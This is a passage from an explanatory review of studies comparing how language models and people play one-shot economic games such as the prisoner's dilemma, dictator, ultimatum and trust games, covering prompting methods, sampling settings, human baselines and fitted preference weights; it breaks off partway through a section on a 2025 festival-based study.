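# Do Language Models Cooperate More Than People? One-Shot Economic Games and Their Human Baselines

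## The games and how language models are made to play them

Economists use small games, with real money at stake, to measure how people treat strangers. Since 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the answers with human results. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect for private gain. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of its choices, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments.

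The 37% summarises the choices of many people, while the 65% summarises many answers from one program, GPT-3.5, which stood to win nothing. To judge whether GPT-3.5 is more cooperative than people, a reader has to know what cooperating costs a player in this game, why anyone would do it, and what researchers actually do when they have a language model "play".

### The prisoner's dilemma

The two players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The dollar amounts below are from one of four versions of the game that students in California played in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot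 Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016).

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 5 for each | S = 1 for you, T = 7 for the other |
| You defect | T = 7 for you, S = 1 for the other | P = 2 for each |

A player who cares only about her own money will defect whatever she believes about her partner. If her partner cooperates, she gets 7 dollars by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If her partner defects, she gets 2 dollars by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q, she expects to get 1 + q dollars more by defecting than by cooperating, which is positive for any q. Two such players get 2 dollars each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

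People cooperate anyway, and several motives could explain why. One is altruism, meaning that a player puts some value on the other player's money. Charness and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called the weight on the other's welfare a coefficient of effective sympathy. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating with a cooperator costs a player 2 dollars and gives the partner 4 more, while cooperating with a defector costs 1 dollar and gives the partner 5 more. A player who values her partner's dollar at more than 50 cents of her own will therefore cooperate whatever she expects her partner to do.

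A player who wants the largest joint total would make the same choice here, since the pair earns 10 dollars if both cooperate, 8 if only one does and 4 if neither does. But this is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. In another of the four versions, R was only 3 dollars, so the pair earned 6 dollars if both cooperated and 8 if only one did. There, the same player would defect against a cooperator.

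The economist Matthew Rabin modelled reciprocity using players who will give up money to be kind to someone who is being kind to them. If both players care enough about reciprocity, mutual cooperation becomes a stable outcome even when the game is played only once. Such a player cooperates only if she expects the other player to cooperate, so a low cooperation rate can come from pessimism about other people as well as from greed.

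### Dictator, ultimatum and trust games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to the other. The other player has no say, so the dictator doesn't have to guess what they will do. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the anonymous, one-shot version as a measure of generosity toward strangers when there is no strategic reason to give. Dictators can still give for more than one reason. One who gives exactly half may be following a rule about fair division, without any particular warmth toward the recipient. But concern for the joint total cannot explain a gift in the ordinary version, because the total is the same however the dictator divides it.

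In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest positive amount. Real responders often reject low offers, giving up money to punish what they see as unfairness. As Perc and colleagues point out, the offer that earns a proposer the most money against real responders is usually well above zero, and in some studies as high as half. An equal offer is therefore weak evidence that a proposer values fairness, since a selfish proposer afraid of rejection could make the same one. The dictator game helps separate the two motives because the second player can't reject the division. If a player gives much less in that game, fear of rejection probably explains the difference.

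In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the investor sends 10 dollars, the receiver gets 30, and both gain if he returns 15. The investor profits only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing.

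The amount the investor sends is usually treated as a measure of trust, but an investor could also send money out of altruism or because every dollar sent becomes three. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) therefore includes a dictator version, in which the receiver still gets triple the amount but the investor knows that none of it can be returned. Money sent in this version cannot come from trust. The study also pairs a trust decision with a gamble in which fixed odds replace the receiver's choice, to separate reluctance to rely on a person from ordinary reluctance to take risks. The receiver's decision is easier to interpret because the joint total no longer changes once the money has arrived. Any return reflects fairness, altruism or a wish to repay the investor's trust.

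### Why one-shot play matters

All these predictions assume that the players meet only once. Repetition changes them, because it gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma in the table, and after each round there is an even chance of another, so they can expect to play two rounds. The first player cooperates until the second defects, and then defects in every later round. If the second player always cooperates, she can expect about 10 dollars. If she always defects, she gets 7 dollars in the first round and 2 in each later one, so she can expect about 9. She therefore does better by cooperating, even if she cares only about her own money.

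Reputation has a similar effect. Perc and colleagues review experiments in which people cooperated more when others could observe their decisions. A single anonymous choice removes both incentives, so any remaining cooperation has to come from how the player regards the other person, or perhaps from habits formed in ordinary life, where people meet again. Repeated play can have a large effect. The human players in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the partners changed.

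Strict one-shot experiments are rare. Charness and colleagues had 348 students make one choice each, with a random and anonymous partner, and knew of no earlier laboratory study in which people made only a single decision. Studies of language models are often less strict, and several use first-round cooperation, the opening choice of a repeated game, as a substitute. This substitute is imperfect because a player may cooperate in the first round to gain more in later ones. Economists showed in 1982 that a selfish player may do best to cooperate until the last few rounds if there is even a small chance that one player will always answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

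### How researchers put a game to a model

In a human session, the experimenter hands out instructions, reads them aloud and takes responsibility for the payments. A researcher testing a model has to put all of this into a prompt, the text sent to the model. Researchers generally start from the human instructions. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, based their task description on psychologists' protocols for human subjects, and Brookins and DeBacker did much the same. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024) reproduce their prompts in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*. In their dictator game, GPT-3.5 was told that it had 10 euros, that the recipient had none, and that the two had been matched at random and would not knowingly meet. It then had to state the amount it would transfer, without giving its reasoning.

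The prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the payoffs for choices A and B and specified that both players chose simultaneously. It also included the instruction to "pretend that you are a human in this single-shot game". The 65% may therefore not reflect GPT-3.5's own disposition, since the model was at least nominally playing a part.

Researchers often use neutral labels such as A and B, because a model might otherwise pick the word "cooperate" because it sounds pleasant. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffled the order of the options. Many models also accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, mostly kept the default, which described the model as a helpful assistant. The dictator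 prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the model as a decision maker paired with another player, and requires a single whole number out of 100 dollars.

The researcher sends the prompt in a fresh session, so that the model has no record of earlier games, and receives one answer. This answer is called a draw because it depends partly on chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures, it raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the most likely answer. At zero, it always takes the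 most likely option. A model that gives A a probability of 80% and B 20% at temperature 1 would choose A about 88% of the time at 0.7, so the setting can change a measured rate. Mei and colleagues and Affonso used 1, while Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used 0.7.

Researchers must then extract a choice from the reply, which may bury the decision in commentary or contain no decision at all. Mei and colleagues asked for the amount in square brackets, extracted it with a pattern-matching program or a second call to GPT-3.5, and checked the results by hand. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, they excluded invalid replies, which made up 1.3% of GPT-4's replies and 12.7% of GPT-3.5's. For the prisoner's dilemma, they kept asking until they had 90 valid answers. In Brookins and DeBacker's study, according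 to Lu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave no clear answer in about 28% of its prisoner's dilemma replies. If a model hedges more often when it would otherwise have defected, excluding the hedged replies makes it look more cooperative than it is. Newer studies avoid much of this problem by accepting only answers in a fixed format.

In games with two roles, the researcher questions the model in each role separately. Bin Tareaf had the same model propose and respond in the ultimatum game. In this setup, a model that always offers half never faces a low offer, so the researcher can't learn whether it would reject one. Bin Tareaf therefore added nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, and ran twenty games at each.

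The researcher repeats the procedure many times and averages the results, taking the share of "cooperate" answers in the prisoner's dilemma or the mean amount in the other games. Mei and colleagues ran 30 separate sessions for each role by default, and Bin Tareaf ran 300 one-shot games per model for most models. The researcher then compares the average with a human baseline, which is the human result chosen for comparison. The models are not paid, and their payoffs are only described in the prompt, whereas the students in California received a dollar or two more for defecting. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not pay the chatbots and could only ask how they would behave. In a one-shot test, the second player may also exist only as a description.

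### Base, chat and reasoning models

The type of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents. Given the rules of a dictator game, it produces a likely continuation, which could be a choice, more rules, or a textbook discussion of the game.

A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank possible answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The early studies tested chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained either one to behave in a particular way in these games. Training a model to be agreeable to users could still make it more generous to a stranger who starts a game with no money.

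A reasoning model has learned to write out its reasoning before it answers. This matters for prompts like Brookins and DeBacker's, which tell the model not to explain itself. If a chat model gets such a prompt, it has to name A or B immediately, with no room to work through the payoffs, whereas a reasoning model can still work through them before its visible answer. Affonso allowed models in reasoning mode up to 16,384 fragments of output per reply, four times the limit for the others, while Bin Tareaf switched the mode off in models where it was optional.

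A model's name can fail to identify the exact version tested. OpenAI kept updating GPT-3.5 under the same name, and Brookins and DeBacker warn that rerunning their programs will not exactly reproduce their results from 9 to 20 June 2023. Mei and colleagues advise researchers to specify a dated snapshot of the model.

### Three views of the results

Some researchers hold that chat models cooperate and share more than people do, as Brookins and DeBacker found for GPT-3.5 and Mei and colleagues found for GPT-4. Others argue that models reproduce human behaviour well enough to stand in for people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) treats them as "implicit computational models of humans", and *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), by Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, supports this view with evidence on cooperation.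 Still others doubt that any general claim about language models will hold, since Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, though in repeated games.

Part of the disagreement concerns the human baseline. Brookins and DeBacker took theirs from a pooled analysis of many experiments, and Mei and colleagues took theirs from games that mostly college and high school students had played on a teaching platform. Researchers also have to decide what repeated draws measure, because thirty answers from GPT-4 may resemble answers from thirty people or thirty answers from one person. The prompt can also change the results. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, about twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and people.

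## The case that chat models cooperate and share more than people

Two studies of OpenAI's 2023 models made this view known. In June of that year, Brookins and DeBacker had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Mei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a wider range of games and compared their play with that of 88,595 people. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so these results are out of date.

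The two teams used different prompts, sums of money and human data, and both found the models more generous and cooperative than people. A quirk in one prompt or one human sample is unlikely to explain both results.

### GPT-3.5 against a pooled human average

Lu and colleagues reproduce the prisoner's dilemma prompt with letters in place of the euro amounts, and report an average cooperation rate of 65.4% for GPT-3.5. The model would still cooperate more than people even if the 28% of replies without a clear choice were all defections. If the 65.4% covers only the clear replies, the cooperation rate would then be 72% of 65.4%, or about 47%, which is ten points above the human figure of 37%.

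For the 37% human figure, Lu and colleagues cite *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), which pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Cooperation varied considerably between games, and in one-shot games the best predictor was how much a player risked losing by cooperating when the other player defected. The 37% is therefore an average over games with different payoffs, and a fair test would compare GPT-3.5 with people playing for the same payoffs.

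In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave away more of its 10 euros on average than people do. Some human dictators keep the whole sum, but GPT-3.5 never did. Brookins and DeBacker concluded that the model reproduces and exceeds human tendencies toward fairness and cooperation, so their paper can also be cited for the view that models resemble people.

### GPT-4 and the equal split

Mei and colleagues tested the 1 March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and the 14 March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Their human data covered 2015 to 2023 and came from MobLab Classroom, a platform for economics experiments. The study is best known for a Turing-style test of whether a model's choices could pass for a person's, but its averages are more relevant here.

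| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $25.70 | $35.20 | $50.00 |
| Trust game: amount sent out of $100 | $43.70 | $36.30 | $46.10 |
| Trust game: amount returned out of $150 | $59.20 | $112.50 | $89.20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: first-round cooperation | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

As dictator, GPT-4 gave exactly 50 dollars in every session. GPT-3.5 gave between 20 and 80 dollars, most often 30. A sizeable share of the human players gave nothing, which neither model ever did.

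GPT-4's giving seems to reflect a rule about fair division more than warmth toward the recipient. Its replies repeatedly used the words "fair" and "equal", and it gave the same amount when Mei and colleagues asked for an explanation or added a witness. GPT-3.5 behaved more like a person weighing their own interest against someone else's. Its average offer rose from 35 dollars in the dictator game to 45 in the ultimatum game, and people's offers also rise between the two games.

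GPT-4 also offered 50 dollars every time it played the ultimatum proposer. Mei and colleagues calculated what each choice would earn on average against a randomly drawn human partner. About 92% of human responders would accept half, so GPT-4 could expect 46 dollars. Human proposers could expect only 33.50 dollars, because about 31% of random human pairings would end in a rejection. A purely selfish proposer who knew how these responders behaved would therefore have offered close to half.

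The researchers asked each model for the lowest offer it would accept as responder. GPT-4's answers clustered at 1 dollar and 50 dollars, with 1 dollar more common. GPT-3.5 most often named 30 dollars and never went above 50. Fewer than a fifth of people would take as little as 1 dollar.

GPT-4 was sometimes willing to accept as little as 1 dollar, but this is not clear evidence of an easygoing nature, because it is also the selfish answer. Its replies suggested selfish reasoning, with phrases to the effect that something is better than nothing. At other times, GPT-4 answered the same question by insisting on an equal share of 50 dollars, which fits its habit of splitting equally.

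### Sending money and sending it back

Mei and colleagues describe the models as more trusting than people, and the caption to their main chart says that both models invest more on average. But their payoff figures show that GPT-3.5 invested less than people did. An investor starts with 100 dollars, and each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total. Human pairs averaged a total of 187.36 dollars, so the average person sent half of the 87.36 dollar gain, or about 43.70 dollars. The same calculation gives 46.10 dollars for GPT-4 and 36.30 for GPT-3.5. The supplement separately reports the same average for GPT-3.5, which supports the method.

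GPT-3.5 was therefore less trusting than people by this measure, and GPT-4 was more trusting by only about 2.40 dollars, with a standard error of about 1.30. The evidence for greater trust is the weakest part of the case. GPT-4 usually sent half and never more, while many people sent everything. The paid web version of ChatGPT, which behaved much like GPT-4 in the dictator game, sent less than 20 dollars on average and most often 10. Its replies focused on risk and losing the money.

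The receivers' results are much stronger. When an investor had sent 50 dollars and the receiver held 150, people returned 59.20 on average, only a little more than the investor had sent. GPT-4 returned an average of 89.20, usually giving back either the investment plus half of the profit (100 dollars) or half of the total (75 dollars). GPT-3.5 returned 112.50 on average, and in a few sessions it returned all 150.

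GPT-3.5 was the most cautious investor and the most generous receiver, so a single scale from selfish to cooperative does not describe it well.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Players on MobLab chose between two cards, "push" to cooperate and "pull" to defect. If both cooperated, each received $400, and if both defected, each received $300. If only one cooperated, the defector received $700 and the cooperator nothing. The game lasted five rounds, but the comparison uses only the first.

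GPT-4's cooperation rate of 91.7% probably comes from 60 first-round choices, judging by the standard errors in the supplement. Against a random human partner, cooperating earns 300 dollars less than defecting, whatever the partner does. If a model cooperates with probability p in n choices, the standard error of its average payoff is therefore 300 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The supplement gives standard errors of 10.70 for GPT-4 and 16.38 for GPT-3.5, and both work out to n = 60. GPT-4 would then have cooperated in 55 of 60 first rounds, and GPT-3.5 in 46 of 60. GPT-4's rate cannot come from the study's usual 30 sessions, where 27 cooperative choices make 90% and 28 make 93.3%, or from the 90 valid answers mentioned in the supplement.

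The supplement also describes 30 sessions of the full five-round game. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of 29 sessions, and GPT-3.5 in 21. If these sessions were separate from the other 60, the two batches add up to the 90 valid answers, and the pooled cooperation rates are about 93% for GPT-4 and 74% for GPT-3.5. On any of these counts, both models cooperated far more often than people, of whom 45.1% cooperated.

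Mei and colleagues kept the default description of GPT-3.5 as an assistant, and it cooperated even more often than when Brookins and DeBacker told it to pretend to be human. This also makes it less likely that the instruction alone explains why it cooperated in Brookins and DeBacker's study.

This cooperation would benefit GPT-4's partner at GPT-4's expense. With a random human partner, GPT-4's first-round choices would earn it 205 dollars on average, compared with 345 for a human player. Its partner would earn 531 dollars instead of 345. Together, the two would earn 47 dollars more than a pair of humans.

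### Estimating the weight on a player's own money

Mei and colleagues then asked what goal would best account for all these choices together. They supposed that a player maximises

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b is a number between 0 and 1. A purely selfish player has b = 1, and a player who cares only about the partner has b = 0. At b = 0.5 a dollar counts equally whoever gets it, so the player maximises the joint total.

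To estimate b, they computed the best score a player with each possible value of b could expect against the human partners. The error is the square of the fraction by which the player's actual choice fell short of that score. For example, a dictator who gives away 50 dollars gets half of what a selfish player could get, so the error at b = 1 is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. The estimate is the value of b with the smallest average error across the games, which was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people.

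The gap between the two best-fitting weights is smaller than it looks. Errors are published for weights in steps of 0.1, and GPT-4's error rounds to 0.03 at both 0.5 and 0.6. For people, the error is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. The difference is much larger when the goal is to maximise the partner's payoff alone, where the error is 0.34 for people and 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4's choices therefore came much closer to maximising the partner's payoff, even though the best-fitting weights are close.

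The formula also fits the dictator game poorly, because no value of b makes an equal split the single best choice. If the dictator gives g of the 100 dollars, the score is b × (100 − g) + (1 − b) × g. For any b above 0.5, the score is highest when the dictator gives nothing, and for any b below 0.5 it is highest when the dictator gives everything. At exactly 0.5 the score is 50 for every possible gift, so GPT-4's equal split scores no better than keeping all the money.

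At b = 0.5, every gift in the dictator game scores the same, so any player, however selfish, has an error of zero. The same is true of the receiver's decision in the trust game, because the total is fixed there too. Mei and colleagues' own figures show human dictators and human receivers fitting b = 0.5 with an error of zero, although they gave much less than the models. The linear formula therefore cannot measure generosity in these two roles, which contain the clearest evidence of it.

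The researchers therefore tried a second formula:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)².

With square roots, each extra dollar counts for less the more a player already has, so the division now matters as well as the total. At b = 0.5, an equal split of 100 dollars is the single best choice, scoring 50, while keeping everything scores 25. In general, the best division gives the dictator (b/(1 − b))² times as much as the recipient. At b = 0.6, that ratio is 2.25, so the dictator gives away about 31 dollars.

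Mei and colleagues estimated b using a related statistical method, in which better-scoring choices are more probable but no choice is certain. This method separated the players clearly in the dictator game, with estimates of 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people. The linear formula had put all three between 0.50 and 0.52.

The best fit in the ultimatum game was b = 1 for both models and people, but this apparent perfect selfishness is an artefact of the formula. Accepting an offer gives both players more than rejecting it, so for any b from 0 to 1 the best policy is to accept everything. Rejecting a low offer to punish the proposer therefore always counts as a mistake, and the loss is smallest at b = 1, where only the responder's own small share matters. Representing spite would require a negative weight on the other player's money, which the formula doesn't allow.

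In MobLab's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 300 dollars and gives the partner 400 more, whatever the partner does. The linear formula favors cooperating when 400 × (1 − b) is greater than 300 × b, so the weight b must be below 4/7, or about 0.571. A player with b = 0.5 always cooperates and a player with b = 0.6 always defects. Neither fits a population in which 45% cooperate, and the single human value of 0.6 probably averages over people with very different attitudes. Mei and colleagues note that human choices varied most and fitted the formula worst.

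The threshold also explains how nearly identical estimates of b can correspond to very different cooperation rates. The statistical method put b in this game at 0.572 for people, 0.570 for GPT-3.5 and 0.568 for GPT-4. Because payoffs run to hundreds of dollars, a change of 0.004 close to the threshold is enough to raise the predicted cooperation rate from about 45% to about 92%.

Even a well-chosen b does not account for how GPT-4 responded to defection. A player who maximises the joint total should keep cooperating with a defector in this game, because the pair then gets 700 dollars instead of 600. But when the partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 switched to defection in the second in every session where it had cooperated. In the five-round game, it cooperated again in the third round in 25 of 30 sessions, although the partner had defected twice. Reciprocity, or an attempt to steer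 the partner back to cooperation, would explain this better than a fixed concern for the total.

### Five chatbots in 2024

Results from one company's models might reflect that company's training. The MobLab comparison's four authors all joined a follow-up, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models from five developers. It used the same games, prompts and human data, and collected 50 valid replies from each model in each game. The team fixed the model versions on 31 July 2024.

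| Model | Developer | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 60% |
| People on MobLab | | 45.1% |

All five models cooperated more than people, which is the best evidence that the pattern is not limited to OpenAI's models. Gemini cooperated in 60% of its 50 replies, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its rate was only roughly two standard errors above the human rate. The other four models were far above the human rate.

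The money games showed the same tendency. As dictators, most of the models gave half. As investors, Claude sent 53.20 dollars on average and Gemini 51.20, while the others mostly sent 50, all more than the human average of 43.70. As receivers, GPT-4o and Claude usually returned 100 dollars out of 150. Xie and colleagues repeated the estimate of b and again found a best fit of 0.5 for the models and 0.6 for people, though this estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier one.

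Gemini fitted the pattern least well. In the ultimatum game, it offered the other player 90 to 99 dollars in many of its replies, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign of strong altruism. Yet most of its dictator gifts were equal splits, and it is hard to see why it would give away far more in a game where the other player can refuse. A selfish proposer in a textbook keeps 90 to 99 dollars, so Gemini may have stated its own share instead of the other player's. Gemini looked more selfish than people in the public goods game, in which four players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits them all. Its estimated weight on its own payoff was 0.61, compared with 0.53 for people.

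The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) played more conservatively than the 70-billion-parameter version in the prisoner's dilemma, as investor, and as proposer in the ultimatum game. The evidence that chat models cooperate more than people was therefore strongest for the largest models of mid-2024.

Not all later models have shared more than people. In 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* compared ten models with human proposers. Four were consistently more generous than people, and two were consistently less generous. Whether the other four were more or less generous than people depended on how much money was at stake.

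### Negotiation, disputes and care

In the 2023 results, the models departed from human behaviour mostly by being more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues thought this might suit the models to negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei called the results more optimistic than concerning and said they should increase people's trust in AI for certain tasks.

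The argument works better for some of these jobs than for others. In every game, the model played for itself with imaginary money. A caregiver's generosity benefits the person in care, but a negotiator's generosity to the other side comes at the client's expense. In the first round of MobLab's prisoner's dilemma, a client represented by GPT-4 would have expected 140 dollars less than one represented by a typical human player. A reputation for cooperating might earn some of that back in repeated dealings, but the first-round figures do not measure that effect.

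Mei and colleagues also worried that the models' choices varied so little. A chatbot that always splits money equally has far more effect than one person who does the same, because it deals with enormous numbers of people. They warned of a loss of diversity in personalities and strategies, especially in new settings and important decisions. In the interview, Mei named product design, policymaking and education as areas where the narrow range of preferences would be a limitation.

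The researchers also described the limits of their findings. Because the human players were students, the researchers wanted a broader reference population. They used a handful of prominent games and suggested designing tests around the specific tasks people give a model. They also tested only a few versions of one chatbot at one point in time, and asked readers to treat the results as an illustration of a testing method, not as broadly representative of AI.

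## The case that models reproduce human cooperation

When Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play for itself as a helpful assistant, it cooperated in about nine out of ten first rounds. Other researchers told a model what to care about, asked it to predict a stranger's decision, or had it reason at length before choosing. Several of them got results close to human ones and conclude that language models have learned a good deal about how people behave. If so, models may cooperate too much because of the way researchers question them.

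### Simulated people with different motives

The economist John Horton made an early version of this argument in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economic theory relies on *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who calculates rationally. Horton proposed using a language model as *homo silicus*. Researchers give the model money, information and preferences, then observe its choices. Models learn from text in which people discuss prices, bargains and wages, so they may contain a lot of information about economic behaviour.

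Horton tried this on versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with six two-option dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had published in 2002. In one, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A selfish dictator takes the 600, while one who wants the largest combined total gives up 100 so that the other player gains 400.

The most capable version, text-davinci-003, chose the efficient option, the one with the larger total payoff, when Horton didn't tell it what to value. Human dictators disagreed in five of the six games. To get similar variety from the model, Horton added a sentence to the prompt telling it to care only about fairness between the players, only about the total, or only about its own payoff. Text-davinci-003 changed its choices to match each instruction. The weaker versions almost always took the selfish option whatever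 the instruction, possibly just because it was listed first.

### Fitting a mixture to human choices

No single persona matched the human results, so Horton looked for a mixture that did. Each persona gets a 1 for a game if it picks the left-hand option and a 0 if it picks the right-hand one. The mixture's predicted share of left-hand choices in that game is then

w₁ × (selfish choice) + w₂ × (efficient choice) + w₃ × (fair choice),

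where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of the three personas in an imaginary population. The best weights are those with the smallest average squared gap between the predicted and the human shares across the six games. They came to about 52% selfish, 32% efficient and 15% fair.

In one game, the dictator gets 400 either way and chooses whether the other player gets 400 or 750. Only the fair persona chooses 400, so the best mixture predicts that 15% of dictators will do so, 16 percentage points below the 31% of people who did. In another game, the dictator chooses between 200 for themselves with 800 for the other player, and nothing for either. All three personas choose the 200/800 split, as did every human dictator, so the mixture's prediction is exact.

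A later version of the paper warns against concluding that real dictators come in these three types. The weights do show how far the uninstructed model was from people. To make GPT-3's choices match human ones, Horton had to make about half of the simulated population care only about its own money. This result supports the claim that a model can imitate human choices, but it also fits the rival claim that an uninstructed model is less selfish than people.

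GPT-3 might also have memorized the published results. When Horton asked it what share of people had chosen the left-hand option in four of the games, it answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the correct figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. It therefore could not recite the results, although it might still have learned the general findings.

### Predicting whether someone will accept an offer

Researchers can also ask a model what somebody else would do. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) did this with the ultimatum game. In a typical prompt, Mr. Wagner had $10 and offered Ms. Huang $4, and the text ended just before her decision. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

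The largest model tested on this game, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, closely followed the human acceptance rates. It predicted that people would almost always accept offers of half or more and would rarely accept 0 or 1 dollar. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer.

Aher and colleagues guarded well against tuning the prompt to get the result they wanted. They revised the wording only to make the model more likely to answer with one of the two permitted words, and looked at the acceptance rates afterwards. But the game is famous, and descriptions of it were almost certainly in the model's training data. The differences between men and women also look exaggerated. The model gave a man a 60% chance of accepting 2 dollars from a woman, and a woman a 20% chance of accepting the same offer from a man. Human studies have found such differences, but not consistently.

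Aher and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 only on general-knowledge questions, not on this game. Most of the people those models simulated gave the exact melting point of aluminium. The researchers suspect that training the models to be truthful caused this. If they are right, training a chat model to be a good assistant can make it worse at imitating ordinary people, possibly including how generous they are.

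### A less generous GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell showed how much instructions could change the amount GPT-3.5 gave in the dictator game. They wrote three descriptions for each of four characters, such as "a selfless philanthropist" for the altruistic one and "a shrewd businessperson" for the selfish one. A control group had a neutral description or none.

| Description given to GPT-3.5 | Average share given away |
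|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

The control group, which is the most relevant here, gave less than the 25.7% that people gave on MobLab and about half of the 35.2% that Mei and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Phelps and Russell tested three snapshots of the model, including the 1 March 2023 snapshot that Mei and colleagues had used. About 9% of the control group's answers seem to be missing because the model refused to play or made an invalid choice. Even if all the missing answers had been equal splits, the average would have been about 21%.

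The prompt probably explains much of the difference, because it included the statement that "the object is to earn money for yourself". This is good evidence that GPT-3.5's generosity depended on how researchers asked, but it does not show that the model gives less than people would, since people might also give less after reading that statement.

Phelps and Russell think a model's cooperativeness is hard to measure for two reasons. A model has no intrinsic character, because each prompt calls up a different one from a large range. Details that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as capitalization, can also change the answer, so they varied these details at random across 450 simulated participants.

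### A festival crowd and three small models

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that models match human cooperation. Its human data came from a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, where more than 500 visitors played one-shot games on tablets. They played each game against a random opponent, and their points earned them lottery tickets. Their average age was 31, so they were a broader group than the usual students.

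Mutual cooperation always paid R = 10 points and mutual defection P = 5. The other two payoffs changed from game to game, with S running from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15. This makes 11 × 11 = 121 different games, and only some of them are prisoner's dilemmas:

| Game | Payoffs | What a selfish player does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | S above 5, T below 10 | Always cooperates |
| Snowdrift game | S above 5, T above 10 | Does the opposite of the other player |
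| Stag hunt | S below 5, T below 10 | Does the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S below 5, T above 10 | Always defects |

The researchers gave the same 121 games to three small models that anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played every game 20 times. The prompts assigned no personas, so a model's answers to the same game could vary only by chance.

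### Four ways of getting an answer

The results depended heavily on how the researchers obtained a choice. When they first asked for only the letter of the chosen option, Llama's cooperation looked almost random across the grid. They then let the model write a long answer and had Qwen extract the decision. With this method, Llama cooperated more in the harmony games, where cooperating always earns the player a higher payoff.

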